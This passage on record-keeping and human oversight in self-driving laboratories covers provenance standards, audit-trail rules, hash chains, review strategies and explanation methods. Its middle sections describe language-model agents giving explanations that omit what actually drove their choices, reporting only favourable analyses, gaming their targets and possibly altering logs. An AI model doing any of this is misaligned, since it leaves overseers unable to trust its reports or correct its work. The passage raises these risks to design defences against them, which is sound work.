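The table gives a full record for the earlier colour-matching example, in which the software chose mixture B over A and C. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry for experiment 13 |
|---|---|
| Objective | Version 2: highest colour-match score, 0 to 100. J. Moreno replaced version 1 on 3 March, before experiment 1 |
| Data snapshot | Results of experiments 1 to 12, except 7 (empty well) |
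| Model and settings | Gaussian process, software version 1.4.2; upper confidence bound with κ = 2 |
| Random seed | 20417 |
| Candidates and scores | A: 80 + 2 × 2 = 84; B: 74 + 2 × 6 = 86; C: 60 + 2 × 9 = 78 |
| Choice | B, the highest value |
| Approvals | J. Moreno approved the search range on 3 March; nobody reviewed this experiment individually |
| Commanded conditions | Red 50, yellow 80, blue 40, water 80 microlitres; reading after 60 seconds |
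| Realised conditions | Red 50.2, yellow 79.6, blue 38.6, water 80.1 microlitres, by weight; reading after 64 seconds; 22.8 °C; dye lots R3, Y5 and B2 |
| Raw data | Absorbance at three wavelengths, in the plate reader's original file; last calibration 2 March |
| Result | Score 70, error about 2 |
| Validity verdict | Valid: all volumes within 5% of the command, all readings within the instrument's range |

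The candidate scores show that B beat A by only two points, so a slightly more cautious setting would have changed the choice. A record that named only the winner would leave this out. The colour mixer can make millions of mixtures, so a real laboratory would probably save only the best few dozen candidates and use the data, settings and seed to regenerate the rest.

The approvals field distinguishes approval of a range from approval of a single experiment. If it contained only the word "approved", a reader might assume that someone had looked at mixture B.

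A language-model agent has no formula to record, so its entry needs the exact prompt, the model's name and version, the sampling settings, every tool call with its output, and the full reply. The model version can make a large difference. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, reran BioDiscoveryAgent, a published agent that chooses which genes to switch off in cells. On one dataset, it found an average of 31.6 of the genes it was looking for, compared with the 60.7 its developers had reported. The gaps on three other datasets were much smaller. The researchers used the public code and suspect that the company behind the language model had updated the model.

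### Commanded and realised conditions

Realised conditions are what physically happened in an experiment, rather than what the software commanded. Suppose a partly blocked tip had delivered 30 microlitres of blue dye instead of 40. The score would then describe a different mixture, but a record of only the command would link it to B. The surrogate model would lower its prediction for B, even though the laboratory had never made B.

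GPT-5's protein campaign had a similar gap, since the model did not receive the plates' actual incubation times until Step 3. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists other ways an experiment can depart from a sound plan unnoticed, including contamination and sample mix-ups.

The laboratory cannot know the realised conditions exactly, so it has to estimate them from measurements. Xu and colleagues point out that a measurement helps only if it gives information about the quantity being estimated. A balance measures how much liquid the robot delivered, but a camera image of the robot beside the vessel may not show the amount. They also recommend giving a remade sample a new identifier. Otherwise, readings from the original and the replacement could be recorded under the same one.

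Xu and colleagues use five categories for the validity verdict: valid positive, valid negative, inconclusive, execution failure and censored. A censored result is known only to lie in some range, such as a reading from a saturated detector. The laboratory must decide in advance how to assign these categories, or people may be tempted to reject readings because they are disappointing. Categories like these could have helped ÓPTIMA, which gave the same worst score to a recipe the robot could not mix and to droplets the camera could not find.

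### A contaminated reagent in a chain of five experiments

In a hypothetical protein campaign, the laboratory measures yield by brightness. Its standard recipe normally gives a reading of 100, and the laboratory repeats it on a schedule to correct for instrument drift. No one knows that enzyme lot 42 is contaminated and reduces the yield by a fifth.

| Experiment | Enzyme lot | Reason for the choice | Raw reading | Recorded score |
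|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | Random start | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 42 | Model fitted to experiment 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 41 | Model fitted to experiments 1 and 2 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 42 | Scheduled repeat of the standard recipe | 80 | Used for drift correction |
| 5 | 41 | Model fitted to experiments 1, 2 and 3 | 88 | 110 |

In experiment 4, the instrument reads 80 for the standard recipe, and the software treats this as a sign that the instrument has become less sensitive. It therefore multiplies the next reading by 100/80, or 1.25, which raises experiment 5 from 88 to 110 and makes it the best result so far.

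When someone discovers the contamination, a search for lot 42 finds experiments 2 and 4 but misses experiment 5, the false record, which used clean enzyme. To find it, the lab must also have recorded which readings went into each later calculation.

The affected experiments need different repairs. Experiment 2 needs repeating, because its recipe would have given a reading of about 75 with clean enzyme. The 90 from experiment 3 is correct and should stay in the data, but the software chose that recipe because of the wrongly poor result from experiment 2. The choice of experiment 5 has the same problem, and its score should also be restored to 88, which the laboratory can do only because it kept the raw reading. The choices of experiments 1, 2 and 4 are sound, because none of them relied on a bad result.

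The laboratory can check whether the contamination changed the choice of experiment 3 by running the optimiser again without the reading from experiment 2. If the optimiser picks the same recipe, the error didn't affect that choice. This check matters in a long campaign because a Bayesian optimiser normally refits its model to all the data. If the tenth of 500 experiments is bad, the 490 later choices all depend on it to some extent, and rerunning the optimiser can identify which would have been different. Rerunning it can't supply the results of the experiments the laboratory would have run instead, so the campaign may have to continue from the corrected data.

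### PROV and PROV-AGENT

Tracing such a chain by hand is slow, so laboratories need a format that software can search. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. PROV describes the history of data using entities (things such as a reagent lot or a reading), activities (such as an experiment or a calculation) and agents (the people or software responsible).

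Standard relations connect these items. In the example, experiment 2 *used* lot 42, and the 60 *was generated by* experiment 2. The calculation that chose experiment 3 *used* the 60 and *was associated with* the optimiser. A program that starts at lot 42 and follows the links forward will reach experiment 5 by two routes, one through the model's data and another through the drift correction. It will also reach lot 42 if it starts at the false record and follows the links backward.

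*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It adds items for the agent itself, each tool use, each call to a language model, the prompt, the response, and the model with its settings. These items join the same network as the physical data, so an investigator can trace a faulty part back to the sensor reading and the prompt behind it.

Souza and colleagues studied a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several settings for the next one, a program scores them, and an agent based on GPT-4o picks one. The agent also receives its earlier decisions, so one mistake can affect the rest of a print with thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues give five example searches, including one that finds where faulty data came from and which later results it affected.

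They ran these searches on an imitation of the printer's workflow because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how many errors people found with the system or how much faster, so the work shows that such tracing is possible but not how much it helps. The searches also can't find information that nobody entered, such as an unrecorded enzyme lot.

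### Adam's records

The robot scientist Adam had a complete formal record of its work more than a decade earlier. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam identified twelve genes responsible for specific reactions in yeast, and that its developers recorded the work in formal logic. A program can therefore search the hypotheses as well as the measurements.

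Adam could start about 1,000 experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. A person who spent one second on each would need over 55 hours to look through a day's observations, so a record this large is of little use unless software can read it.

*On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* calls such detailed records a natural by-product of robot scientists, because "Everything they do can be made explicit". This was true of Adam, whose hypotheses were statements in logic, but it is only partly true of a language-model agent. A laboratory can log everything the agent reads, writes and runs, but the calculation the model uses to choose an experiment is not a list of reasons that can be copied into a record.

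### Audit-trail rules

Companies that make medicines already have to keep tamper-resistant records. In the United States, the relevant rules are in 21 CFR Part 11. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail that the computer generates automatically. The trail must record when operators create, change or delete records, and a change must not hide the earlier information.

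The European Union's equivalent for manufacturers is Annex 11. Under the European Commission's (2011) version, companies should consider an audit trail based on risk, and document the reason for any change or deletion of relevant data. The Commission's 2025 draft revision, prepared with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, is stricter. It would require systems to log every manual action by a user, including who made a change, the old and new values, the time and the reason.

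These rules focus on changes people make to records. The draft requires a full account if a technician changes a reaction temperature from 60 to 65 °C, but if an optimiser selects 65 °C from thousands of possible temperatures, none of these clauses require the laboratory to record the rejected options, the data snapshot or the random seed. A laboratory could therefore follow all the rules and still be unable to explain why it ran an experiment.

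PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, on AI, comes closer. It would require companies to record which features of the data contributed to a model's decision and, where applicable, how confident the model was. But these requirements would apply when a company tests the model, not each time the model makes a decision in use.

The draft also covers only models that stay fixed and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It says that other models, including language models, should not be used where they could directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This restriction appears to include ordinary Bayesian optimisers, because they refit their surrogate model after each experiment. The annex doesn't apply to research laboratories that don't manufacture medicines.

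Neither European draft appears to be final. On 4 November 2026, the consultant Sachin Bhandari wrote in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received about 1,300 comments and expected to finish by the end of the year. GMP Publishing counted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11, which still needed detailed review in mid-2026. The exclusion of language models may also be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026 where experts were asked how the annex could accommodate models that adapt or give variable outputs.

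Self-driving laboratories could still borrow from these rules, especially the draft requirement that people can search and sort the audit trail. Bhandari describes a company whose AI tool rated manufacturing incidents by risk. Each rating looked reasonable, and staff approved them all. He and the company discovered only by comparing several months of ratings that incidents at one site were never rated above medium. The tool's training data included nothing from that site.

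### Whether a stated reason is the real one

An example search in PROV-AGENT retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision" from the language model's own response. Like the colour-mixing agent's saved reasons, that response may not be what researchers call a faithful explanation, one that describes what produced the choice.

In a common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers ran such tests in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the rate at which the models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%. The same summary notes that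 reasoning models are still more faithful than other language models.

In a laboratory, the hint could be a remark in the prompt that last year's team liked 65 °C. An agent might choose 65 °C because of that remark but explain the choice by citing trends in the data. Every sentence of the explanation could be true, even though it omits the remark. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a model can appear faithful but remain hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor.

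Other experiments change the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer despite a serious mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used inserted errors and concluded that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often continue writing long after they have settled on one. An agent's account of a hard calculation may therefore deserve more trust than its justification for an easy choice.

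An agent's choice can also fail to match its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this with simulated poker, where a program can calculate a reference action for every decision. Wang checked separately whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from its conclusion. The mismatch was mainly between the reasoning and the conclusion.

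In about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, agents based on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, estimated the numbers correctly and restated their own rule, but then reached a conclusion that contradicted it. They erred on the side of caution in 99.5% of these cases. Telling the agents to apply the rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. A laboratory agent with the same habit might calculate upper bounds of 84, 86 and 78 for three mixtures, then choose the one with 84 because it seemed safer. A program that recalculates the choice from the stated rule would catch this error.

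Some evidence also supports the use of stated reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help a second model predict its behaviour. For example, if the explanation for a diagnosis is the patient's age, the second model can predict what happens to the diagnosis when the age changes. The explanations improved predictions, and did so more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own behaviour contains some information that another model's plausible guess lacks.

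### Scientific agents and their evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports similar problems in more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents across eight fields. The choice of language model explained 41.4% of the variation in performance and behaviour, compared with 1.5% for the software around it, so better prompts and tools may not fix poor reasoning. The paper concludes that the way these agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. A material they discover may still be excellent, but the evidence for that has to come from tests of the material, not from the agent's account.

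*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested agents on systems whose mechanisms the researchers knew but the agents did not. The agents could repair systems they could not explain. Sometimes they collected the evidence needed for the right explanation but did not use it in their conclusion. A log that lists the evidence beside the conclusion can therefore make it look as if the agent based its conclusion on that evidence, even when it did not.

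Gupta and colleagues tested this connection by giving BioDiscoveryAgent false results. In each of five rounds, the agent chose 128 of more than 18,000 genes to test, looking for those with a strong effect on a cell. After each round, one version received the true results and another received results the researchers had shuffled among the genes. An agent that learned from its experiments should have done worse with the shuffled results.

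With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the agent found an average of 265 genes across five datasets when it received true results and 270 when it received shuffled ones. Random choices would have found about 155 at most. The agent's success therefore came from the model's prior knowledge of genes, not from the experiments. Yet BioDiscoveryAgent's format requires the model to write a reflection and a research plan in every round, and a reader of those notes could easily have believed that the agent was learning from the results.

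Gupta and colleagues compared the number of successes, so shuffling the results may have changed which genes the agent picked without changing how many were right. The models they tested are also old now. The Claude Opus 5 agent in the colour-mixing campaigns must have used its measurements, because it matched all three targets even though its instructions did not mention colour. The shuffling test is still useful because it takes few resources to run and works on any agent. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) argues that agents should pass this test, and proposes sending results through a surrogate model so that people can measure how much the results affect each choice. Hur and Lee have not yet reported any results.

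### Rerunning a choice with altered inputs

A laboratory can test an agent's stated reason for choosing an experiment by changing the factor that the agent called decisive. *Position* (2026) describes this method for language models in general. If the reason is faithful, the model's behaviour should change as the reason implies. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

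Suppose an agent proposes 65 °C and explains that experiment 12, the best so far, used a similar temperature. The prompt also contained the remark about last year's team. The laboratory reruns the same model 20 times with each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Runs that propose about 65 °C |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 of 20 |
| Experiment 12 given a poor result | 15 of 20 |
| Remark about last year's team removed | 4 of 20 |

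In this invented case, the remark influenced the agent's choice far more than experiment 12 did, although the agent never mentioned the remark. All 60 reruns would cost about $9 at the colour-mixing agent's average of about 14 cents per choice.

If either factor alone was enough to make the agent choose 65 °C, changing one at a time would show no effect, so the laboratory should also try changing both. The reruns show how the model tends to behave in that situation but can't prove what caused the original choice. They also require the original version of the model, which the company may withdraw, so it makes sense to test important choices during the campaign.

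An agent's written reasons are therefore most useful as suggestions to check. They can help people notice a faulty stock solution or a mistaken assumption, as GPT-5's notebooks helped people notice inconsistent replicates. They are weak evidence of why the agent made a choice, and no evidence that it took an action. If an agent writes that it checked the calibration, only the log of tool calls can show whether it opened the calibration file.

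### Failed runs and selective records

Missing entries can make a record misleading even when every entry in it is accurate. Suppose a laboratory attempts 100 experiments, obtains valid measurements from 60, and finds 12 good materials. Its success rate is 12% if all attempts are counted, but 20% if only valid measurements are. Xu and colleagues recommend separately reporting the numbers of attempted experiments, valid measurements, selected candidates and independently confirmed findings.

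Missing results do more harm when the failures are related to the property under study. Suppose ten batches of a gel at one concentration have strengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The strong gels clog the nozzle, so the laboratory can measure only the four with strengths of 4 or less. Their average is 2.5, although all ten average 5.5. If the software drops the failed runs, it will wrongly rate this concentration as giving weak gels and avoid it. Recording each clogged nozzle would at least let people see that the data are incomplete.

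An agent can also record selectively, for instance by analysing data in five ways and reporting only the result that looks best. To guard against this, the logging should not depend on the agent. In the system built by Souza and colleagues, code around each tool saves the inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs, whether or not the agent mentions it. Tools without this code are not logged, so the laboratory must also prevent the agent from using them.

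### Protecting the record

People or agents might also alter entries later. The draft revision of Annex 11 from PIC/S would keep the audit trail switched on and prevent any user from editing it. Only an administrator with no part in the regulated work could turn it off, and doing so would create an entry. The equivalent for a self-driving laboratory would be to let the agent add entries but never change or delete them, and to deny it access to the log's settings.

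A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. It makes tampering easier to detect because changing even one digit in the file almost certainly produces a different code. If each entry contains the hash of the previous one, altering experiment 13 makes its hash differ from the one stored in experiment 14. To hide the change, someone would have to recalculate the hash stored in every later entry. The laboratory can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside organisation, whose copy nobody in the laboratory can change.

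A hash chain protects an entry only after the system stores it, so if a technician types in the wrong enzyme lot, the chain will preserve the mistake.

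## Keeping scientists informed and deciding when they step in

A decision record lets people trace a mistake afterward. To stop a mistake from spreading, someone has to catch it while the campaign is still running, but a self-driving laboratory can run experiments much faster than anyone can review them.

### Seventeen hours of review a day

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a day, and a scientist needs ten minutes to review each one carefully by reading the proposal, comparing it with earlier results and looking at the raw data. Reviewing all 100 would take almost 17 hours. A scientist who did nothing else for eight hours would get through 48, and one who could spare an hour would get through six.

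Some laboratories are much faster. GPT-5's protein campaign tested 29,527 recipes in six months. One person spending ten minutes on each would need about 615 working days. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take more than 9,000 people working full time.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda posted online in 2026, predicts that human attention will become the scarce resource as AI agents do more research. Its author and some colleagues already have trouble managing a handful of agents, and sometimes fail to notice when an agent games its target. The account is informal and concerns agents that work on computers, but laboratory scientists' time is just as limited.

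### Four ways to spend an hour

If people can't review everything, the laboratory needs a rule for choosing what to show them. Suppose one scientist has an hour a day to review the 100 experiments.

She could approve every experiment before it runs. She would have 36 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a temperature of 900 °C but not to check a calculation. She would also have to answer the machines every 14 minutes, day and night. Someone who judges experiments one by one can also miss a pattern across them, as staff did at the medicines company whose AI tool never rated one site's incidents above medium.

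She could instead approve a whole day's experiments as a batch. She would then have time to notice that they all fall in one corner of the search range, but she might overlook one strange recipe among 99 ordinary ones. Batches also slow the software's learning, because it has to choose all 100 experiments before it has any results. She can avoid this by approving only a range and letting the software choose within it, but she would not see the individual experiments in advance.

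A third option is to review six experiments at random. A single faulty experiment has only a 6% chance of being among them, but a recurring fault is more likely to be caught. If five experiments a day share the same fault, she has a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them on a given day and a 79% chance over five days, by which time the laboratory has run 500 experiments. The advantage of random sampling is that nobody has to guess what might go wrong.

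Finally, she could wait for alarms. At A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots stop when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student, who may be asleep, gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. A jam is easy to detect, but many other faults are not. Suppose one experiment in 100 is faulty, and an alarm catches 90% of the faulty ones but also goes off for 5% of the sound ones. It will go off about six times a day, which leaves her just enough time to check every alarm in the hour. But only 15% of the alarms will be genuine, and after several false ones a busy scientist may not look closely at the next.

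| Method | How the hour is spent | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every experiment | 36 seconds on each | Errors that take longer to find, and patterns across experiments |
| Approve by batch | One hour on the day's plan | A single odd recipe, and faults that arise during the run |
| Random sample | Ten minutes on each of six | Rare faults |
| Alarms on exceptions | Ten minutes on each of about six alarms | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for, and errors that improve the score |

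Most alarms respond to results that look bad, so they can miss errors that improve the score, such as a glowing impurity that looks like a record for brightness. These errors are the most worrying to miss, because they are what a wrong objective produces. A laboratory can catch some of them by sending its best results for review as well as its worst.

A combination of methods covers more than any single method. If the laboratory made its alarm less sensitive, so that it went off for 2% of sound experiments, the scientist would get about three alarms a day. She could spend the other half hour on two randomly chosen experiments and the day's best result. The less sensitive alarm would probably miss a few more of the faults it was built to catch. The laboratory should still require individual approval for anything irreversible, as the safety gate at Duke does.

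### People who watch machines

These calculations assume that the reviewer stays alert and knows what a fault looks like. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why both assumptions are doubtful. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with rare failures. But people learn to handle failures by doing the routine work, and they lose the skill when they stop.

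Da Silva, Du and Eyal argue in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026) that the same thing could happen in automated laboratories. They worry most about young scientists, who may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong with it. Their opinion article doesn't measure how skills change in such laboratories, but it cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about AI making things up rose from 51% to 64%. Even a scientist who distrusts AI in general can overlook one bad experiment in 100.

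The better evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system (software that applies rules taken from experts), which then failed. People who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and were slower to decide once it stopped working. Those who had kept some control lost less understanding. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from working on a problem to watching the system solve it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not cure it, and that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a scientist who glances at a dashboard between meetings.

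A reviewer should have something to do besides approve. She can write down which experiment she would run next before she sees the software's choice, and run a few experiments by hand each month. Her colleagues can also plant faults for her to find. If she finds six out of ten, the laboratory knows roughly how well her review catches faults of that kind. There is little evidence yet on these practices in self-driving laboratories, but they require few resources.

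### A Shapley value worked by hand

A reviewer can work faster if she can see why the software proposed an experiment. A Bayesian optimiser's record may show that one candidate had a higher value than another, but not which settings raised its value. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with ShapleyBO, a method based on Shapley values, which divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the experiment's settings, and the winnings are the acquisition function's value.

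In an invented example, a reaction has two settings, temperature and amount of catalyst. The acquisition function is the upper confidence bound from the earlier colour example, μ + 2σ, where μ is now the predicted yield and σ its uncertainty. The software calculates this bound with neither, one or both settings fixed at the proposed values, and averages over the possible values of any setting that is not fixed.

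| Settings fixed at the proposed values | Predicted yield μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Temperature only | 62 | 4 | 70 |
| Catalyst only | 48 | 9 | 66 |
| Both | 70 | 10 | 90 |

The proposal scores 30 points more than the average experiment. If the software fixes temperature first, temperature adds 10 points (from 60 to 70). If it fixes the catalyst first, temperature adds 24 (from 66 to 90). The Shapley value of temperature is the average of these, 17. The catalyst's value is the average of 20 and 6, which is 13. The two values add up to the 30-point difference.

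With more settings, the software averages over every order in which it could fix them. For p settings, this gives

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where φⱼ is the Shapley value of setting j, S is any group of the other settings, |S| is the number of settings in the group, and v is the bound when the software fixes that group.

The software can also apply the method separately to the predicted yield (μ) and the uncertainty (σ). All 17 of temperature's points come from the predicted yield, but only 3 of the catalyst's 13 do, and the other 10 come from uncertainty. So the software chose this temperature because the predicted yield there is good, and this amount of catalyst mostly because nobody has tried it. A chemist who knows that this much catalyst always clogs the reactor now has a good reason to refuse the experiment.

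Unlike the reasons a language-model agent gives, Shapley values come from the calculation used to choose the experiment. They describe the surrogate model, not the chemistry. If a faulty instrument has fed the model wrong data, the values will still accurately explain how the experiment was chosen, even though the choice was bad.

Shapley values might still help someone discover a wrong objective. In the colour-mixing campaigns, the amount of red dye barely affected the score on the second target, so the Shapley value of red for the predicted score would probably have been close to zero. A scientist who cared about the colour would have found that odd.

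### Tests of whether explanations help

Rodemann and colleagues tested ShapleyBO on a back exosuit, a garment that helps its wearer lift and lower things, with a separate setting for each. They used data from 15 people who had compared pairs of settings while picking up a light load, and simulated 40 campaigns for each person. In every campaign, an optimiser proposed settings and a simulated wearer could overrule it. The wearer did so when the ratio of the two settings' Shapley values for the predicted score was very different from the ratio the wearer's own experience suggested.

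Teams that used Shapley values found better settings than the optimiser alone for all 15 people. They also beat the simulated wearer alone and teams that used other rules to overrule the optimiser. The advantage was statistically significant for ten of the 15. But a second Bayesian optimiser simulated the human, and it cannot misread explanations or get tired of reading them. The test therefore shows that the values contain useful information, but not whether people can use it.

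For *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust the six settings of a simulated machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. An optimiser recommended settings that were slightly wrong, and participants had five attempts at each egg. They cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The explanation listed the settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others, as a bar chart, a set of rules or a sentence.

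Participants succeeded with 29% of eggs when they had no explanation and 54% when they had one, and the format of the explanation made no detectable difference. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the eggs with explanations always came second, although Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit this. The explanations were also close to hints, because they told people which settings were wrong and roughly where to look for better ones.

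The more important limitation for oversight is that every explanation was true. Participants' trust in the system rose along with their success, and Chakraborty and colleagues found no sign that people relied too much on the explanations, but the experiment could hardly have revealed overreliance without including false ones. A laboratory reviewer needs to notice the occasional bad proposal, and an explanation that makes her more trusting could make that harder.

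### Choosing between two candidates

Collaborative and explainable Bayesian optimisation, or CoExBO, regularly involves the scientist in choosing experiments. In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) designed it for experts who can say which of two recipes looks better but can't express their reasons as a formula. The Optometrist Algorithm relied on plasma physicists to make similar comparisons, but it had no surrogate model.

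The software first learns the scientist's preferences from comparisons between random pairs of recipes, 100 pairs in the published tests. Each round then has four steps:

1. The software proposes two candidates. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would choose the first. The second also takes the scientist's preferences into account.
2. It shows Shapley values for both, along with maps of the surrogate model and of the preferences it has learned.
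3. The scientist picks one, and the laboratory runs it.
4. The software updates both models and estimates the probability that she picked the better candidate.

Her preferences count for less as the data accumulate. If the software were completely sure of what she prefers, their weight in the predictions behind the second candidate would be

1 / (1 + γt²)

where t is the number of the round and γ is a constant, set to 0.01 in the tests. The weight is 99% in the first round, 50% in the tenth and 6% in the fortieth. The two candidates therefore become more and more alike, and in the long run even a scientist who always chooses badly can't keep the search from doing as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Adachi and colleagues call this a no-harm guarantee. It is a statement about very long campaigns, though, and they acknowledge that the method may do worse in the short term. Few laboratories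 would be comforted to hear that a campaign of 15 experiments would have recovered eventually.

Four battery researchers tried CoExBO on two searches for the electrolyte with the highest conductivity. One search used the same kind of mixture as the robot Clio, and the other included a solvent unfamiliar to all four researchers. When they saw explanations, they picked the better candidate more often and the search converged faster. CoExBO converged faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation with or without explanations.

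This is the most relevant of the three tests because real experts made decisions about real materials, but four people are too few to show how experts in general would respond. Two of them also behaved in ways that Bainbridge might have recognised. One relied heavily on the software's suggestions at first, and another kept trusting their own preferences after the surrogate model had improved. The participants also tended to expect the explanations to reveal the whole science of the problem, but the explanations only describe a model fitted to a few dozen measurements.

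### When a smooth learning curve is bad news

Some instruments choose measurements too quickly for anyone to compare the candidates. Sergei Kalinin, Yongtao Liu and their colleagues work with one, a scanning probe microscope, which moves a fine tip across a surface. At each chosen spot, it applies a voltage and records how the material's electrical polarisation switches, producing a loop-shaped curve. The software starts with an image of the whole surface and learns to predict the loop at any spot from the small patch of image around it. A neural network condenses each patch into a few numbers, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them.

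In *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions in Explainable Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues, 2023), the software quickly decides where to measure, while people make slower decisions about the objective (such as the area inside the loop), the acquisition function, and the balance between promising spots and uncertain ones. To judge whether this policy is working, they watch a learning curve, which plots the model's average uncertainty after each measurement.

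A smooth fall in uncertainty can look like progress when a campaign is actually stuck. In *Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics*, Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated many campaigns on recorded data from a film of lead titanate, starting each with five random spots. Over the first 50 steps, uncertainty in the healthy campaigns fell unevenly, with sharp peaks when the microscope came across an unusual structure. In the others, uncertainty fell smoothly from the start. These campaigns kept measuring around the same few spots, which had rare structures, and ignored the most common structures.

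An alarm set to go off when uncertainty rises would therefore interrupt healthy campaigns and miss the stuck ones. A map of where the microscope has measured is more informative because it shows the clusters directly. A similar map might have helped in the colour-mixing campaign where the Bayesian optimiser settled into a narrow range of reds. Once people notice the problem, they can change the objective, tell the software to explore more, switch to another acquisition function or choose the next few spots themselves.

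Liu and colleagues also propose a forensic review after the campaign. For each step, the review compares the model's prediction at the time with the prediction of the final model, which is based on all the measurements. Large differences show when the software was relying on an inaccurate model of the sample.

People can also use the review to test the objective. Because the microscope saves the whole loop and not just its area, they can work out which spot the software would have measured next if the objective had been the loop's height. They can do this for only one step at a time, since a different choice would have produced different data from then on. If most of the choices would have changed, the campaign's data may be a poor guide to the loop's height. Liu and colleagues demonstrated these methods on recorded data, which let them compare alternative paths through the same sample. They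 didn't measure whether people who used the methods made better decisions.

### The advisor on Polybot

People can't watch a learning curve all day, so another approach is to have software monitor it and alert them when something changes. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an "AI advisor", built for Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. The researchers got the idea from software for stock traders. The advisor analyses results as they arrive, and if performance declines, it prompts the researchers to decide whether to change the strategy or the search range.

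They used it to improve a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. The objective multiplied how easily charges move through the polymer by how much charge a given volume can store. Progress stalled after 12 trials, and the researchers switched to a different model to guide the search. After 64 trials, the best film scored 1,275 farads per centimetre per volt-second, 150% more than films made by spin-coating, the usual method. The team then studied ten of the samples in detail and found two structural features that help the polymer store charge.

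The 150% gain doesn't show how much the people contributed, because it compares the entire system, robots included, with a different way of making films. Dai and colleagues also ran a comparison that kept the original model. It shows the benefit of changing the model, but software could have made the same change by following a rule, such as "switch after several trials without progress". To isolate the human contribution, they would have needed a campaign in which software switched models automatically, and to isolate the advisor's, one in which researchers watched the results without the advisor.

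Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/AE accelerates electronic polymer discovery* credits the platform with reducing cognitive bias, which Dai and colleagues propose only as a hypothesis. According to the University of Chicago's *'AI advisor' helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, communication is still mostly one-way. The advisor informs the researchers but doesn't learn from their decisions.

The advisor uses scientists' limited attention sensibly, since it alerts them when their judgement is most likely to help. But it tracks progress towards the objective, so if the objective is wrong, the score may climb steadily without triggering an alert.

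### Agents in a quantum laboratory

Language-model agents make most of these decisions themselves in a University of Oxford laboratory that works with superconducting qubits, the basic units of one kind of quantum computer. These qubits need frequent recalibration. *Developing AI agents for self-driving quantum laboratories* describes how the agents divide the work. Some turn written instructions into code, others evaluate the measurements, and a central agent manages the procedure and decides whether to repeat a step or move on. The agents calibrated qubits and produced entangled states (states in which qubits share correlations that ordinary objects cannot have) about as well as expert researchers.

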